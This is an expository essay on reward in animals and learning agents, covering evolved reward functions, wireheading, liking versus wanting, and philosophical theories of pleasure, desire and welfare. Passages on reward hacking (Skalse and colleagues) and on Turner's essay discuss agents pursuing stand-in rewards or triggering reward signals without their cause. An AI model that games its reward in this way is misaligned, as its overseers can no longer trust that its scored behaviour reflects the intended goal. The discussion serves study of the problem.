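The function and the criterion give different results in three of the four rows, and none of the rows shows what the mouse was trying to get.

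Sugar in the gut causes learning, as sunlight causes growth, but its signal also ranks the animal's options. If one drink produces more of the signal than another, learning favours that drink, and a mouse that keeps choosing the other falls short by that ranking. The sensor cannot rank drinks alone. When researchers silenced the brainstem neurons that receive the gut's signal, mice no longer developed a preference for sugar. The sensor could still detect glucose, but its activity no longer ranked anything. Strictly speaking, then, the training criterion belongs to the sensor and the learning system together.

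A circuit can also have a function without supplying a criterion for learning, as is probably true of the swallowing circuit. Conversely, the electric current in Olds and Milner's experiment trained rats, although natural selection never favoured any animal for responding to an electrode. A circuit therefore needs more than a function to specify an objective, but the animal does not have to want the signal.

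### Why evolution need not reward fitness

If natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, one might expect an ideal reward function to reward exactly that. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed with simulated agents why it need not. They defined the best reward function as the one whose learners end up fittest:

r* = the reward function r that maximises the average of F(h)

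Here h is the whole life history of an agent that learns from r in some environment, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and the average is taken over all the environments in which such agents might live. The agent never receives F and learns only from r.

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for each step on which it was not hungry, and eating relieved hunger for only one step. Drinking did not directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 on each step. The positions of the food and water varied between agents, so each agent had to learn them. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

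| Agent's condition | Fitness gained per step | Reward per step under the best function |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The best reward function penalised thirst in a hungry agent by 0.04 per step, although thirst itself did not reduce fitness. Every function that outperformed the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. If only fitness is rewarded, an agent's first drink does not affect its reward until the agent has crossed the grid and eaten. The value of that meal then has to pass back to the water step by step. With the thirst penalty, drinking improves the reward at once.

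The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. A drink keeps thirst away for ten steps on average, so it spares a hungry agent a total penalty of about 10 × 0.04 = 0.4. A meal raises the reward from −0.01 to 0.5, a gain of 0.51. If the penalty were ten times as large, a drink would spare the agent about 4, and it might collect more reward by staying near the water than by going to eat. Singh and colleagues found reward functions that kept agents free of thirst for much longer but left them less fit, because they ate too seldom. The penalty resembles the hints covered by the shaping theorem, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this penalty leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

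In a second experiment, the best reward function was even further from fitness. The agents could open boxes, and food was available only for a moment after a closed box opened. In one version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions still made opening a box slightly better for a hungry agent than doing nothing (−0.01 against −0.05). Agents with this function spent the first half of life opening boxes for no benefit, which an observer might well call play, and were ready to exploit the food as soon as it appeared. Agents with fitness-based rewards had to start learning about boxes at that point.

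In both experiments, the reward function captured what was true of every environment, such as the usefulness of water, while the learned values captured what was true of one environment, such as where the water was. This is a reason for a brain to have both innate rewards and learned values. It doesn't show that evolution found the best reward function for any real animal, because Singh and colleagues wrote down the fitness function themselves and searched a limited set of rewards exhaustively, which natural selection cannot do.

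The reward function that best serves fitness may not be fixed. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward function aligned with evolution when maximising reward also maximises fitness. The paper notes that when agents evolve together, each one's fitness depends on what the others do, so their reward functions keep changing without settling. A reward that was once well aligned can also persist after conditions change. For example, a liking for sugar helps an animal when sugar is scarce but may harm it when sugar is plentiful.

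### A puzzle about reward

These simulated agents were built to maximise reward, so there was little question about what they sought, but the question does arise for people. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk at a symposium on philosophy and reinforcement learning, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) argued that theorists give reward two roles that may be incompatible. Reward has to be simple enough for an innate circuit to generate, because it updates the brain's values. It also has to be what the agent ultimately seeks, because values are supposed to be estimates of future reward. A burst of activity from the gut fits the first role but is unlikely to be what a scientist or a parent ultimately wants.

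*Nativism* identifies reward with innate signals from things like high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm. De Font-Reaulx grants that this fits the standard learning rule best, since the same stimuli keep producing the same signals. He objects that science and love would then matter only as means to more of those signals. Philosophers have long made the same complaint about psychological hedonism, the theory that people seek only pleasure.

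A nativist can add to the list of innate rewards. Singh and colleagues count rewards for exploration and play as primary and hard-wired, so a scientist's curiosity need not be an indirect way of getting food. This answers only part of the objection, because if the nativist still claims that people seek reward, then the scientist wants the signal that discoveries produce rather than the discoveries themselves.

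On the *goal-based view*, reward is achieving goals that people have acquired, such as proving a mathematical conjecture or seeing their children flourish. This fits what seems to motivate people. The theory that people learn new set points is at least partly a version of this view. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Julia Haas describes evolved signals and self-set goals as complementary sources of reward and leaves open how the brain assigns either kind.

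De Font-Reaulx raises two problems for the goal-based view. If people acquire ends by learning, something must already determine which new ends count as an improvement, and the ends themselves were supposed to do that. Such ends also differ from innate rewards. A mouse can get sugar hundreds of times a day, but a mathematician proves a given conjecture once, perhaps after ten years, and the proof comes too late to train the work that led to it. Signals of progress could train that work instead, but proponents of the view would then have to explain where those signals come from.

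### Reward signals as evidence

De Font-Reaulx's own proposal, *evidentialism*, is that innate reward signals update the brain's values, but those values estimate a hidden quantity he calls basic value, not the signals themselves. He compares this with sight, in which signals from the retina change the brain's estimate of a tree's distance but are not what the brain is estimating.

In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u of each step the agent takes. The agent cannot observe θ. It receives a signal o, whose probability depends on both the step and θ, and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

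P(θ after the signal) is proportional to P(o, given the step and θ) × P(θ before the signal)

Suppose a drink is equally likely to be good (basic value 1) or worthless (basic value 0). A good drink triggers the signal with probability 0.9 and a worthless one with probability 0.1. After one signal, the probability that the drink is good is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, so the agent's estimate of the drink's basic value rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

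The brain need not perform this calculation. De Font-Reaulx points out that the temporal-difference rule also works if the signal takes the place of reward:

error = o + γV(next) − V(now)

V then converges to the correct long-run total of basic value if the signal is unbiased, meaning that the average of o equals u for each kind of step. The proof also requires the learner to keep a separate value for every situation. An unbiased signal can still be noisy. If a drink with a basic value of 1 produces signals of 0.5 and 1.5 equally often, the errors cancel out over time.

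A signal can instead be wrong in a consistent direction. In De Font-Reaulx's example, an agent's basic value is healthy eating, but its signal responds to sugar. The numbers below are invented, and eating ends each trial.

| Food | Basic value | Sugar signal | Value after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lentils | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Apple | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sweet drink | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The learner ranks the foods in the reverse of their true order, and more experience only makes it more confident in that ranking. A much smaller mismatch can also cause problems. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a stand-in reward unhackable if getting more of it can never mean getting less of the true reward. They show that stand-ins usually fail this test, even when they only leave out some terms or blur fine distinctions.

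The temporal-difference version also exposes a weakness in the case for evidentialism. Its formula is the ordinary one with o in place of r. A mouse that treats the gut signal as evidence would make the same corrections and choices as a mouse whose only goal is the signal itself, so this kind of learning gives no reason to prefer either theory.

Evidentialism therefore has to rely on cases where people revise a value without receiving a new signal. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less. The information could have directly changed the person's estimate of basic value. But the person might also expect to gain weight or feel guilty, and a planner who cares only about future reward signals would take those into account.

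It is also unclear what makes a signal misleading. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation in proportion to its size, and does not claim that the signals detect real goodness in the world. He says we could explain the psychology of someone who organises a whole life around holiness even if nothing is holy. That is a reasonable reply, but the convergence result compares the learner's estimate with a true θ. If there is no true θ, an agent can still *regard* a signal as misleading, but learning cannot bring its estimate closer to the truth. Evolutionary function could supply a true θ, since a sugar signal without energy is a misfire by that standard. But the learner would then be estimating something like health or fitness, and people often knowingly prefer other things.

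### Triggering the signal without its cause

*Wireheading* means triggering a reward signal without its usual cause, as Olds and Milner's rats did by pressing a lever that sent electric current into their brains. The current counts as a success by the training criterion, because learning responds to the signal regardless of its source, but it is a failure in terms of evolutionary function. The theories disagree about whether an animal that understood what it was doing would want the current.

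If nativism is a theory of what people ultimately seek, a person offered such an electrode should want it above all else. De Font-Reaulx objects that we treat milder versions, such as compulsive phone scrolling, as a problem and can resist them when we reflect. On the goal-based view, a mathematician who wants to prove a conjecture gains nothing from a device that merely produces the feeling of having proved it. The device could still train her. If her brain computes progress by comparing her situation with her goal, a current applied to the circuit that makes this comparison would reinforce whatever she was doing at the time.

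Evidentialism treats the current as false evidence. In the example with the drink, suppose the agent knows a laser will trigger the signal whether the drink is good or not. The signal then has probability 1 in both cases, so the estimate stays at 0.5. A plain temporal-difference learner with a learning rate of 0.5 would raise it to 0.75 regardless of what it knew about the laser. De Font-Reaulx likens the false signal to an optical illusion that we can discount once we know its source. The comparison may also help his critics, because many illusions look just as compelling after we understand them. Evidentialism can explain why the rats kept pressing, because they could not know where the signal came from. It is harder for evidentialism to explain why some people cannot put down an app even when they know exactly why it holds their attention.

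Resistance to wireheading can also be explained without a hidden quantity. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that reward changes an agent without thereby becoming the agent's goal. He mostly has artificial agents in mind, but his main example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see my friends." Few of those thoughts were about reward, so strengthening them is unlikely to make the person seek reward for its own sake. That would be more likely if the person had gone to the shop thinking about how to activate a reward circuit.

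Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without pizza over pizza without reward. He argues that training need not produce such agents, because although it favours whatever gets more reward, it equally favours seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the only rewarded place in a maze is also the only red one, an agent that seeks red gets as much reward as one that seeks reward, so training favours both equally. Evolution likewise selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care about reproductive success above all. Once people care about their dogs, for example, they have a reason to refuse the electrode, because they can foresee that it would lead them to neglect their dogs.

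Mathematical proofs that learning converges on the most rewarding behaviour assume that the learner tries everything often enough, so they do not refute this. Someone who has never taken a particular drug has not learned a value for it from experience. This may also explain why the rats with electrodes kept pressing the lever, since they had already pressed it and learned from the current.

Turner later limited the essay to methods that adjust an agent's choices directly, like the simple policy learner in the maze. Brains seem to do more. An animal that can plan might work out that an electrode would be rewarding without trying one. But *Reward Function Design* notes that one common kind of learning system scores plans with its learned value function, not the reward function, and that the two functions give different results in unfamiliar situations. If brains work like this, a person contemplating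 an electrode for the first time judges it by values learned from friends, food and dogs. Turner also concedes that some people do care about reward for its own sake, and that most people offered the pleasure of pizza without the pizza would probably accept.

Even if nobody wants the reward signal, innate circuits still strengthen some behaviour and weaken other behaviour by a standard that the person did not choose. In that sense the brain still has an outer training criterion, and a person who refuses the electrode has learned to pursue something else. It does not follow that this person is failing by the brain's own standard. Natural selection kept the reward signals that worked in animals that learned from them in their usual, limited way, not in animals that maximised them. Singh and colleagues' definition likewise scores a reward function by the life that the learner actually leads.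 A sugar circuit can therefore perform its function perfectly in an animal that never tries to maximise the circuit's activity, and might perform it badly in one that did.

### Do many drives make one objective?

Besides sugar, an animal needs water, salt, warmth and company. In 2021 David Silver and three colleagues argued in *Reward is Enough* that maximising a single reward could account for all the abilities that make up intelligence, in animals as well as machines. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the underlying idea, that all goals amount to maximising one signal, among the assumptions the field should re-examine.

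Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied directly to Silver in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They argue that although evolution may favour only reproductive success, the animals it produces have many objectives, none of which is reproduction itself. Even for salt, there are several signals, from taste, swallowing and the concentration of the blood. They also deny that dopamine, which is an error signal, provides a single common reward. Some brain regions may represent the values of different goods on a common scale, but their relative values change with the animal's condition.

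Suppose an animal can have 10 units of food, 10 units of water, or 4 of each, and it picks the option with the highest weighted sum. If food has a weight of w and water a weight of 1 − w, the options are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, at least one of the first two values is 5 or more, so the animal never picks the mixture, even if it needs both.

This counts against adding up rewards with fixed weights, but not against a single reward. If the animal is short of 5 units each of food and water, and its drive is the sum of the squared deficits, the drive starts at 25 + 25 = 50. Ten units of food alone overshoot by 5, so the drive stays at 50, and the same is true of ten units of water. The mixture lowers it to 1 + 1 = 2. A reward equal to the fall in drive is a single number, and it is largest for the mixture. A single reward can also accommodate a changing exchange rate between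 the two, because one fixed rule can take hunger and thirst as inputs.

Vamplew and colleagues have a better case with strict priorities. If an animal always preferred even the slightest improvement in its breathing to any amount of food, no single number could represent that preference over a continuous range of amounts. But real animals can detect only a limited number of differences. If food could never be worth more than 100 in total, a reward of 1,000 for each noticeable improvement in breathing would produce the same choices. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that pain and hunger cannot share one signal because an animal must respond to pain at once but can go hungry for hours. A single signal could handle that too, by penalizing each second of pain far more than each second of hunger.

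The strongest evidence for several objectives is how the signals train the brain. Nutrients and water in the stomach can both train flavour preferences but apparently not lever pressing, and only water seems to work after a long delay. Vamplew and colleagues cite a proposal by Byrnes that dopamine carries three kinds of teaching signal, for general goals, for carrying out movements and for learning to predict particular events. If different signals train different parts of the brain, there may be no single quantity that all this learning tends to increase. *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, a conference poster, makes a similar point that people seem to learn values through more than one system, and that a person has no unique reward function if those systems use different ones.

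Even if an animal's choices implied one exchange rate between food and water, that rate would reflect the combined influence of several learning systems on its behaviour. We could not infer from it that a single criterion had trained them all.

Nativists can list several criteria without much difficulty, but having several is a bigger problem for evidentialism. Evidentialism does allow for many kinds of signal, just as sight and touch both provide evidence of distance. But de Font-Reaulx holds that every motive tracks the same basic value, so on his view the mind has to convert evidence about thirst, pain and friendship to one scale. If Hayden and Niv are right that the brain usually chooses without such a scale, then for most choices nothing in the mind plays the role he uses to define basic value.

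## Does the reward signal settle what an animal enjoys, wants or benefits from?

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) separates *liking*, the brain's pleasure reaction to something the animal is getting, from *wanting*, an urge to get something, which cues such as the smell of food can trigger. Both are technical terms, because he thinks that either can occur without conscious feeling. If a single quantity lay behind every motive, an animal would presumably work hardest for what it enjoys most. Most neuroscientists in the 1980s believed something similar, and thought that dopamine produced the enjoyment. Berridge recalls sharing this belief until his own experiments on rats went against it.

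### Measuring pleasure by a rat's face

How much an animal eats is a poor measure of liking, because eating also takes motivation. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* recommends putting a taste straight into the mouth and watching the face, so the animal doesn't have to approach the food or choose to swallow it. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, gave rats a millilitre of weak sugar water this way over one minute and filmed them. Frame by frame, they counted pleasure reactions, such as rhythmic tongue movements and paw licking, and disgust reactions, such as gaping and head shaking.

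Researchers used this method to find out why rats that lose their dopamine stop eating. *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989) considered two explanations. Dopamine might help sensations trigger movements of any kind, in which case the rats should react weakly to both sweet and bitter tastes. Or dopamine might make food pleasant, in which case they should mainly lose their reactions to sweetness. According to Berridge, rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine (99 per cent in one experiment) had no urge to eat but still reacted normally to sweetness. Stimulating the dopamine system with an electrode made rats intensely eager to eat but did not increase their pleasure reactions.

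Opioids can increase liking, but only at certain sites. Peciña and Berridge (2005), in *Hedonic Hot Spot in Nucleus Accumbens Shell*, injected rats with DAMGO, a drug that activates one type of opioid receptor. They found one site of about a cubic millimetre where the drug increased pleasure reactions to sugar. *Scientists Pinpoint Brain's Sweet Tooth* (2007), a summary from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, reports that the drug produced two to four times as many of these reactions there as elsewhere in the same region. It also reduced negative reactions to a bitter taste by 25 per cent. At the other sites, pleasure reactions stayed the same or fell, yet the rats ate more after injections at almost every site, so eating more is not a reliable sign of enjoying food more.

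Murata and Berridge found a similar site in the olfactory tubercle, a part of the striatum that receives signals about smell. Near the midline, DAMGO raised pleasure reactions to 173 per cent of their usual number, while further out it lowered them to 61 per cent. Without sugar in the mouth, the drug produced no pleasure reactions, so the site seems to amplify liking but not create it. *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced "Liking" in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals* (Mitchell, Berridge and Mahler, 2018) also reports that blocking opioids at the accumbens site prevented another drug from increasing liking but did not reduce ordinary liking.

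The finding about dopamine is less secure because another measure gives a different result. Rats lick in bursts, and the bursts get shorter when researchers dilute the sugar water. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reports that a drug that blocks dopamine receptors also shortens the bursts, as if the sugar had become less pleasant. Defenders of the facial method reply that licking is voluntary, so a loss of motivation could shorten the bursts too. But the brainstem can produce the facial reactions on its own, so a normal reaction could be a reflex that remains after the pleasure is lost. The opioid results show that the forebrain can influence these reactions, but they don't show that every loss of pleasure would change them.

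Reports from people support the distinction between wanting and enjoying. Berridge cites studies in which lowering or blocking dopamine did not reduce people's ratings of pleasure from food, cocaine or heroin, but did reduce how much more they said they wanted. He also describes Parkinson's patients on drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. At least 15 per cent of them develop compulsions, such as gambling or shopping, that do not seem to bring them more pleasure than before.

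These results make it unsafe to infer pleasure from motivation. Olds and Milner's rats may have kept pressing the lever without enjoying the current. But the results do not show that liking is distinct from the reward, r, because dopamine neurons signal the prediction error, of which r is only one part. If liking were r, removing dopamine would leave liking intact but stop the animal from learning from it, and an electrode that raised dopamine would increase the error without increasing liking. Both predictions about liking match what Berridge found. To separate liking from r, researchers need an event that trains an animal without pleasing it.

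### Is pleasure the reward itself?

In *On Valence*, the philosopher Carruthers (2023) gives pleasure a role in learning much like that of r. When an apple brings a person more pleasure than they expected, an error signal raises the value their brain stores for apples. Carruthers holds that pleasure represents *adaptive value*, meaning how much something tends to help an organism survive and reproduce. This representation needs no concepts, just as someone can sense that one crowd is larger than another without counting.

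In his main argument, Carruthers says that choosing the more pleasant option and learning from unexpected pleasure are useful only because pleasure usually accompanies things with adaptive value. On the theories of representation he favours, a state represents whatever it carries information about, if carrying that information explains the state's role, so pleasure would represent adaptive value. Natural selection fixed the value of some things, such as drinking when thirsty, and learning extends pleasure to whatever predicts them. Pleasure in his sense therefore includes anticipating reward as well as receiving it, so it does not correspond only to innate reward.

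The philosophers Barlassina and Hayward think that pleasure is a command. As Carruthers describes their view, a pleasant experience includes the instruction "More of me!" and an unpleasant one "Less of me!", where "me" is the experience itself. These commands vary in strength. The proposal explains why pleasure moves us directly, whereas Carruthers thinks it mostly supplies information for a decision. He holds that pleasure represents adaptive value, which would make the pleasure of tasting the sweetener sucralose a kind of mistake. If that pleasure is a command instead, it may be unhelpful but can't be false.

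Carruthers argues against the view that unpleasantness is a command to have less of an experience. On that view, people should look away from gruesome accidents, but they stare at them. Staring makes sense if unpleasantness represents something as bad, because bad things are worth knowing about. A defender of the command view could answer that curiosity produces an opposing command. Carruthers also argues that pleasure depends on the ventral striatum and orbitofrontal cortex, whereas commands should appear in areas that plan actions. This second argument depends on an assumption about where the brain would keep such a general command.

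Barlassina and Hayward give their own counterexample, in which a trainee doctor and an experienced one look at the same injury and both see that it is bad, but only the trainee finds the sight unpleasant. Carruthers replies that the experienced doctor only judges the injury to be bad, while the trainee also has a non-conceptual impression of badness. This reply just relabels the unpleasantness unless the impression can be identified in some other way. Carruthers would point to its effects on learning and choice, but a command could have the same effects.

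Sugar in the gut trains preferences in mice that cannot taste sweetness, and Weber and colleagues describe signals of this kind as subliminal. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, counts the gut's signals for sugar and fat as unconscious pleasure. Reward from the gut then still involves pleasure, but the pleasure isn't felt. On the command view, pleasure is a command for more of an experience, and an unfelt signal seems to involve no experience, so the gut would provide reward without pleasure. Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, avoids choosing between these views by assuming only that the mind assigns reward subpersonally, through processes that are not the person's own judgements.

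Experiments suggest that something can affect people's choices without causing a feeling they can report. Berridge describes one in which thirsty people saw happy, angry or neutral faces too briefly to notice them. Those who saw happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those who saw neutral ones, and those who saw angry faces poured and drank less, but neither group's ratings of their mood changed. In another study, people addicted to cocaine sometimes chose it over salt water at doses too low for them to feel. They chose the drug without getting pleasure from it, unless pleasure can be unconscious, in which case they may have had some that they could not report.

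The gut signal's ability to train an animal doesn't show that the signal is pleasant, unless pleasure is defined that way. To test this, researchers could infuse sugar into a rat's gut while giving it an unfamiliar, calorie-free taste, and record its facial reactions. If the signal itself produces liking, pleasure reactions should increase as the sugar arrives, before the rat has learned what the taste predicts. If they increase only in later sessions, the sugar probably trained the rat to like the taste without producing liking directly. If they never increase, the result would be harder to interpret, because facial reactions may reveal only the pleasure of tastes.

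### Is desire a state of the reward system?

Many philosophers define desiring something as being disposed to bring it about. Warren Quinn objected with the example of a man who turns on every radio he sees but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The man has the disposition, but he does not seem to want the radios on. Timothy Schroeder proposed another definition, the *reward theory of desire*, in 2004 and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in 2014. According to this theory, to desire something for its own sake is to have a brain whose reward system treats it as a reward, that is, uses it to drive reinforcement learning.

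*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) repeats their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer. Juan steps back in rhythm with his partner, who smiles. If the smile triggers learning that makes Juan more likely to repeat the step, his brain has treated the smile, or the approval it signifies, as a reward, and he therefore desires that approval. He can have this desire while asleep, because it is a lasting feature of how his reward system is organised.

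Arpaly and Schroeder argue for the theory in much the way scientists identify a substance. They start from the actions, feelings and thoughts that desires cause, then look for a single brain system that causes them all. They conclude that this is the reward system, which takes in perceptions and thoughts, drives learning, and connects to areas that start movements. Berridge's experiments cast some doubt on this conclusion. If pleasure and motivation can vary independently within the reward system, different parts of it may have different effects, and Arpaly and Schroeder have to specify which parts are the desires.

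Pober makes a related objection. He accepts that desires are states of the reward system, but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong ones. They identify desire with how the system treats something when it arrives, which corresponds to r, whereas he identifies it with the system's expectation of reward, which is closer to V. In his examples, Marge expects to hate frogs' legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. Homer remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it too sweet. The numbers below are invented.

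| | Reward expected | Reward received | Original theory | Pober's theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marge and the frogs' legs | 0 | 1 | She desired them before the first bite | She desires them only afterwards |
| Homer and the chocolate bar | 1 | 0 | He did not desire it | He desired it until he tasted it |

Defenders of the original theory can reply that people don't always know what they desire. Marge may have desired a certain taste without knowing that frogs' legs had it, and Homer may have desired a taste that he wrongly thought the bar would provide. Pober grants that this reply is possible but relies more on an objection about timing. A desire has to move someone before they get what they want, whereas the response to a reward comes after they get it. The disposition to respond is there all along, but it becomes active too late to cause the action.

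Arpaly and Schroeder had already rejected expectations because predictions, unlike desires, can be true or false. Pober answers that a belief and a desire can have the same content but different uses. Someone who believes that tomorrow will be sunny should give up the belief if it rains, whereas someone who desires sun should change the weather if they can. This reply creates a difficulty for his own theory, because the brain revises expected reward when the reward fails to come. Homer's disappointment lowers his expectation, just as rain should change a belief about the weather. Carruthers thinks desires represent value, so he accepts that they can be correct or incorrect, but philosophers who want to keep desires separate from beliefs will find this harder to accept.

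Neither version restricts desire to innate rewards. Under the original theory, Juan's brain could treat approval as a reward because of either evolution or learning. But if learning can't add to the reward function, all intrinsic desires would have to be for innately rewarding things. Pober's theory requires a learned link between a cue and a reward, so a mouse that has never encountered sugar does not yet desire it, even though sugar would reward it. The theories also seem to disagree about Balleine's sated rats, which kept pressing a lever for food that had become less rewarding. On Pober's theory, they still desired the food.

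The choice between the versions affects how we judge addiction. Suppose a drug brings a reward of 1, but after repeated use the brain always predicts 3. Arpaly and Schroeder would count only the 1 as the person's own desire. They treat the other 2 as an extra push that makes the person less blameworthy. Pober counts the whole 3 as desire, so on his view this excuse fails, although others may remain. He acknowledges that he is reinterpreting the findings of Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who don't think these circuits calculate expected reward.

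### What would make a reward good for the animal?

*Hedonism* about welfare holds that an animal's life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. *Desire theories* hold that it goes well to the extent that the animal gets what it desires. On both theories, welfare depends on states that an innate reward signal does not guarantee.

| Case | Pleasure reactions | Motivation to eat or drink |
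|---|---|---|
| A rat without dopamine tastes sugar | Normal | Absent |
| An electrode stimulates a rat's dopamine system | No increase | Strong increase |
| Sugar reaches the gut of a mouse that cannot taste it | Unknown | Grows with experience |

If facial reactions show felt pleasure, a hedonist would say that the rat without dopamine benefits from the sugar, and that the stimulated rat gets no extra benefit from its eagerness. A desire theorist might say that the stimulated rat does get extra benefit and the rat without dopamine gets none, provided that the urge to eat counts as a desire and the rat gets the food. Counting such urges as desires causes a problem in cases of addiction. If an exaggerated prediction is a desire, then satisfying it should benefit the addicted person, unless the theory excludes desires with that kind of origin.

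The mouse's gut sends its signal from the first drink. To conclude that the signal is good for the mouse, a hedonist would have to show that it is a pleasure or causes one, and then either show that the mouse feels this pleasure or argue that unfelt pleasure contributes to welfare. A desire theorist would need something like the reward theory to connect the signal with a desire, and would then have to show that the mouse gets what it desires. MDG, the sugar that the body can't burn, triggers the signal without supplying energy, so a mouse that drinks it gets what it desires if that is the drink, but not if it somehow desires energy. Both theorists also need the ethical premise that pleasure, or getting what one desires, is good for the one who has it, and no brain recording could establish that premise.

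On Carruthers's account, pleasure represents adaptive value. What helps an animal leave descendants may be bad for the animal itself, so pleasure could represent that value correctly and still be a poor guide to the animal's welfare.

Another way to connect pleasure with welfare is to explain both by desire. On this view, the taste of ice cream is pleasant and good for you because you want the experience while you are having it. In *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)*, Kinakin (2026) argues that this conflicts with representationalism, a popular theory of consciousness on which the way an experience feels is entirely a matter of what it represents. According to representationalism, if you try to attend to your experience of honey, you find only the sweetness of the honey. But the desire theory requires you to be directly aware of the experience itself, since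 that is what you want. If Kinakin is right, representationalists need another explanation of why pleasure is good.

Carruthers rejects the desire theory of pleasure for a simpler reason. People enjoy finishing a tedious task without wanting the experience to continue. He instead explains desire in terms of pleasure. In his view, to desire an outcome is to represent it with some pleasure built in. The desire also includes an automatic urge to act, but the pleasure is the part that enters directly into decisions. This account would bring hedonism and desire theories closer together, but they could still disagree, because a person can imagine an outcome with pleasure and be disappointed when it comes.

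The same questions affect which animals have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. Carruthers notes that researchers attribute pleasure and displeasure, in the broad sense, to almost all animals that can learn what is good or bad for them, including snails. If moral status requires feeling, a snail's ability to learn from reward does not show whether it has moral status. If having desires is enough, the reward theory might imply that any animal with the right kind of learning system has moral status, whether or not it feels anything.

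The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that science cannot determine whether animals feel emotions, because the best evidence of a feeling is what someone says about it. Berridge replies that we can't be certain about other people's feelings either, so demanding certainty only for animals is a double standard. That is a good reason not to assume rats feel nothing. But Berridge also gives examples of people having emotional reactions without noticing them, which make it harder to infer a feeling from a rat's face.
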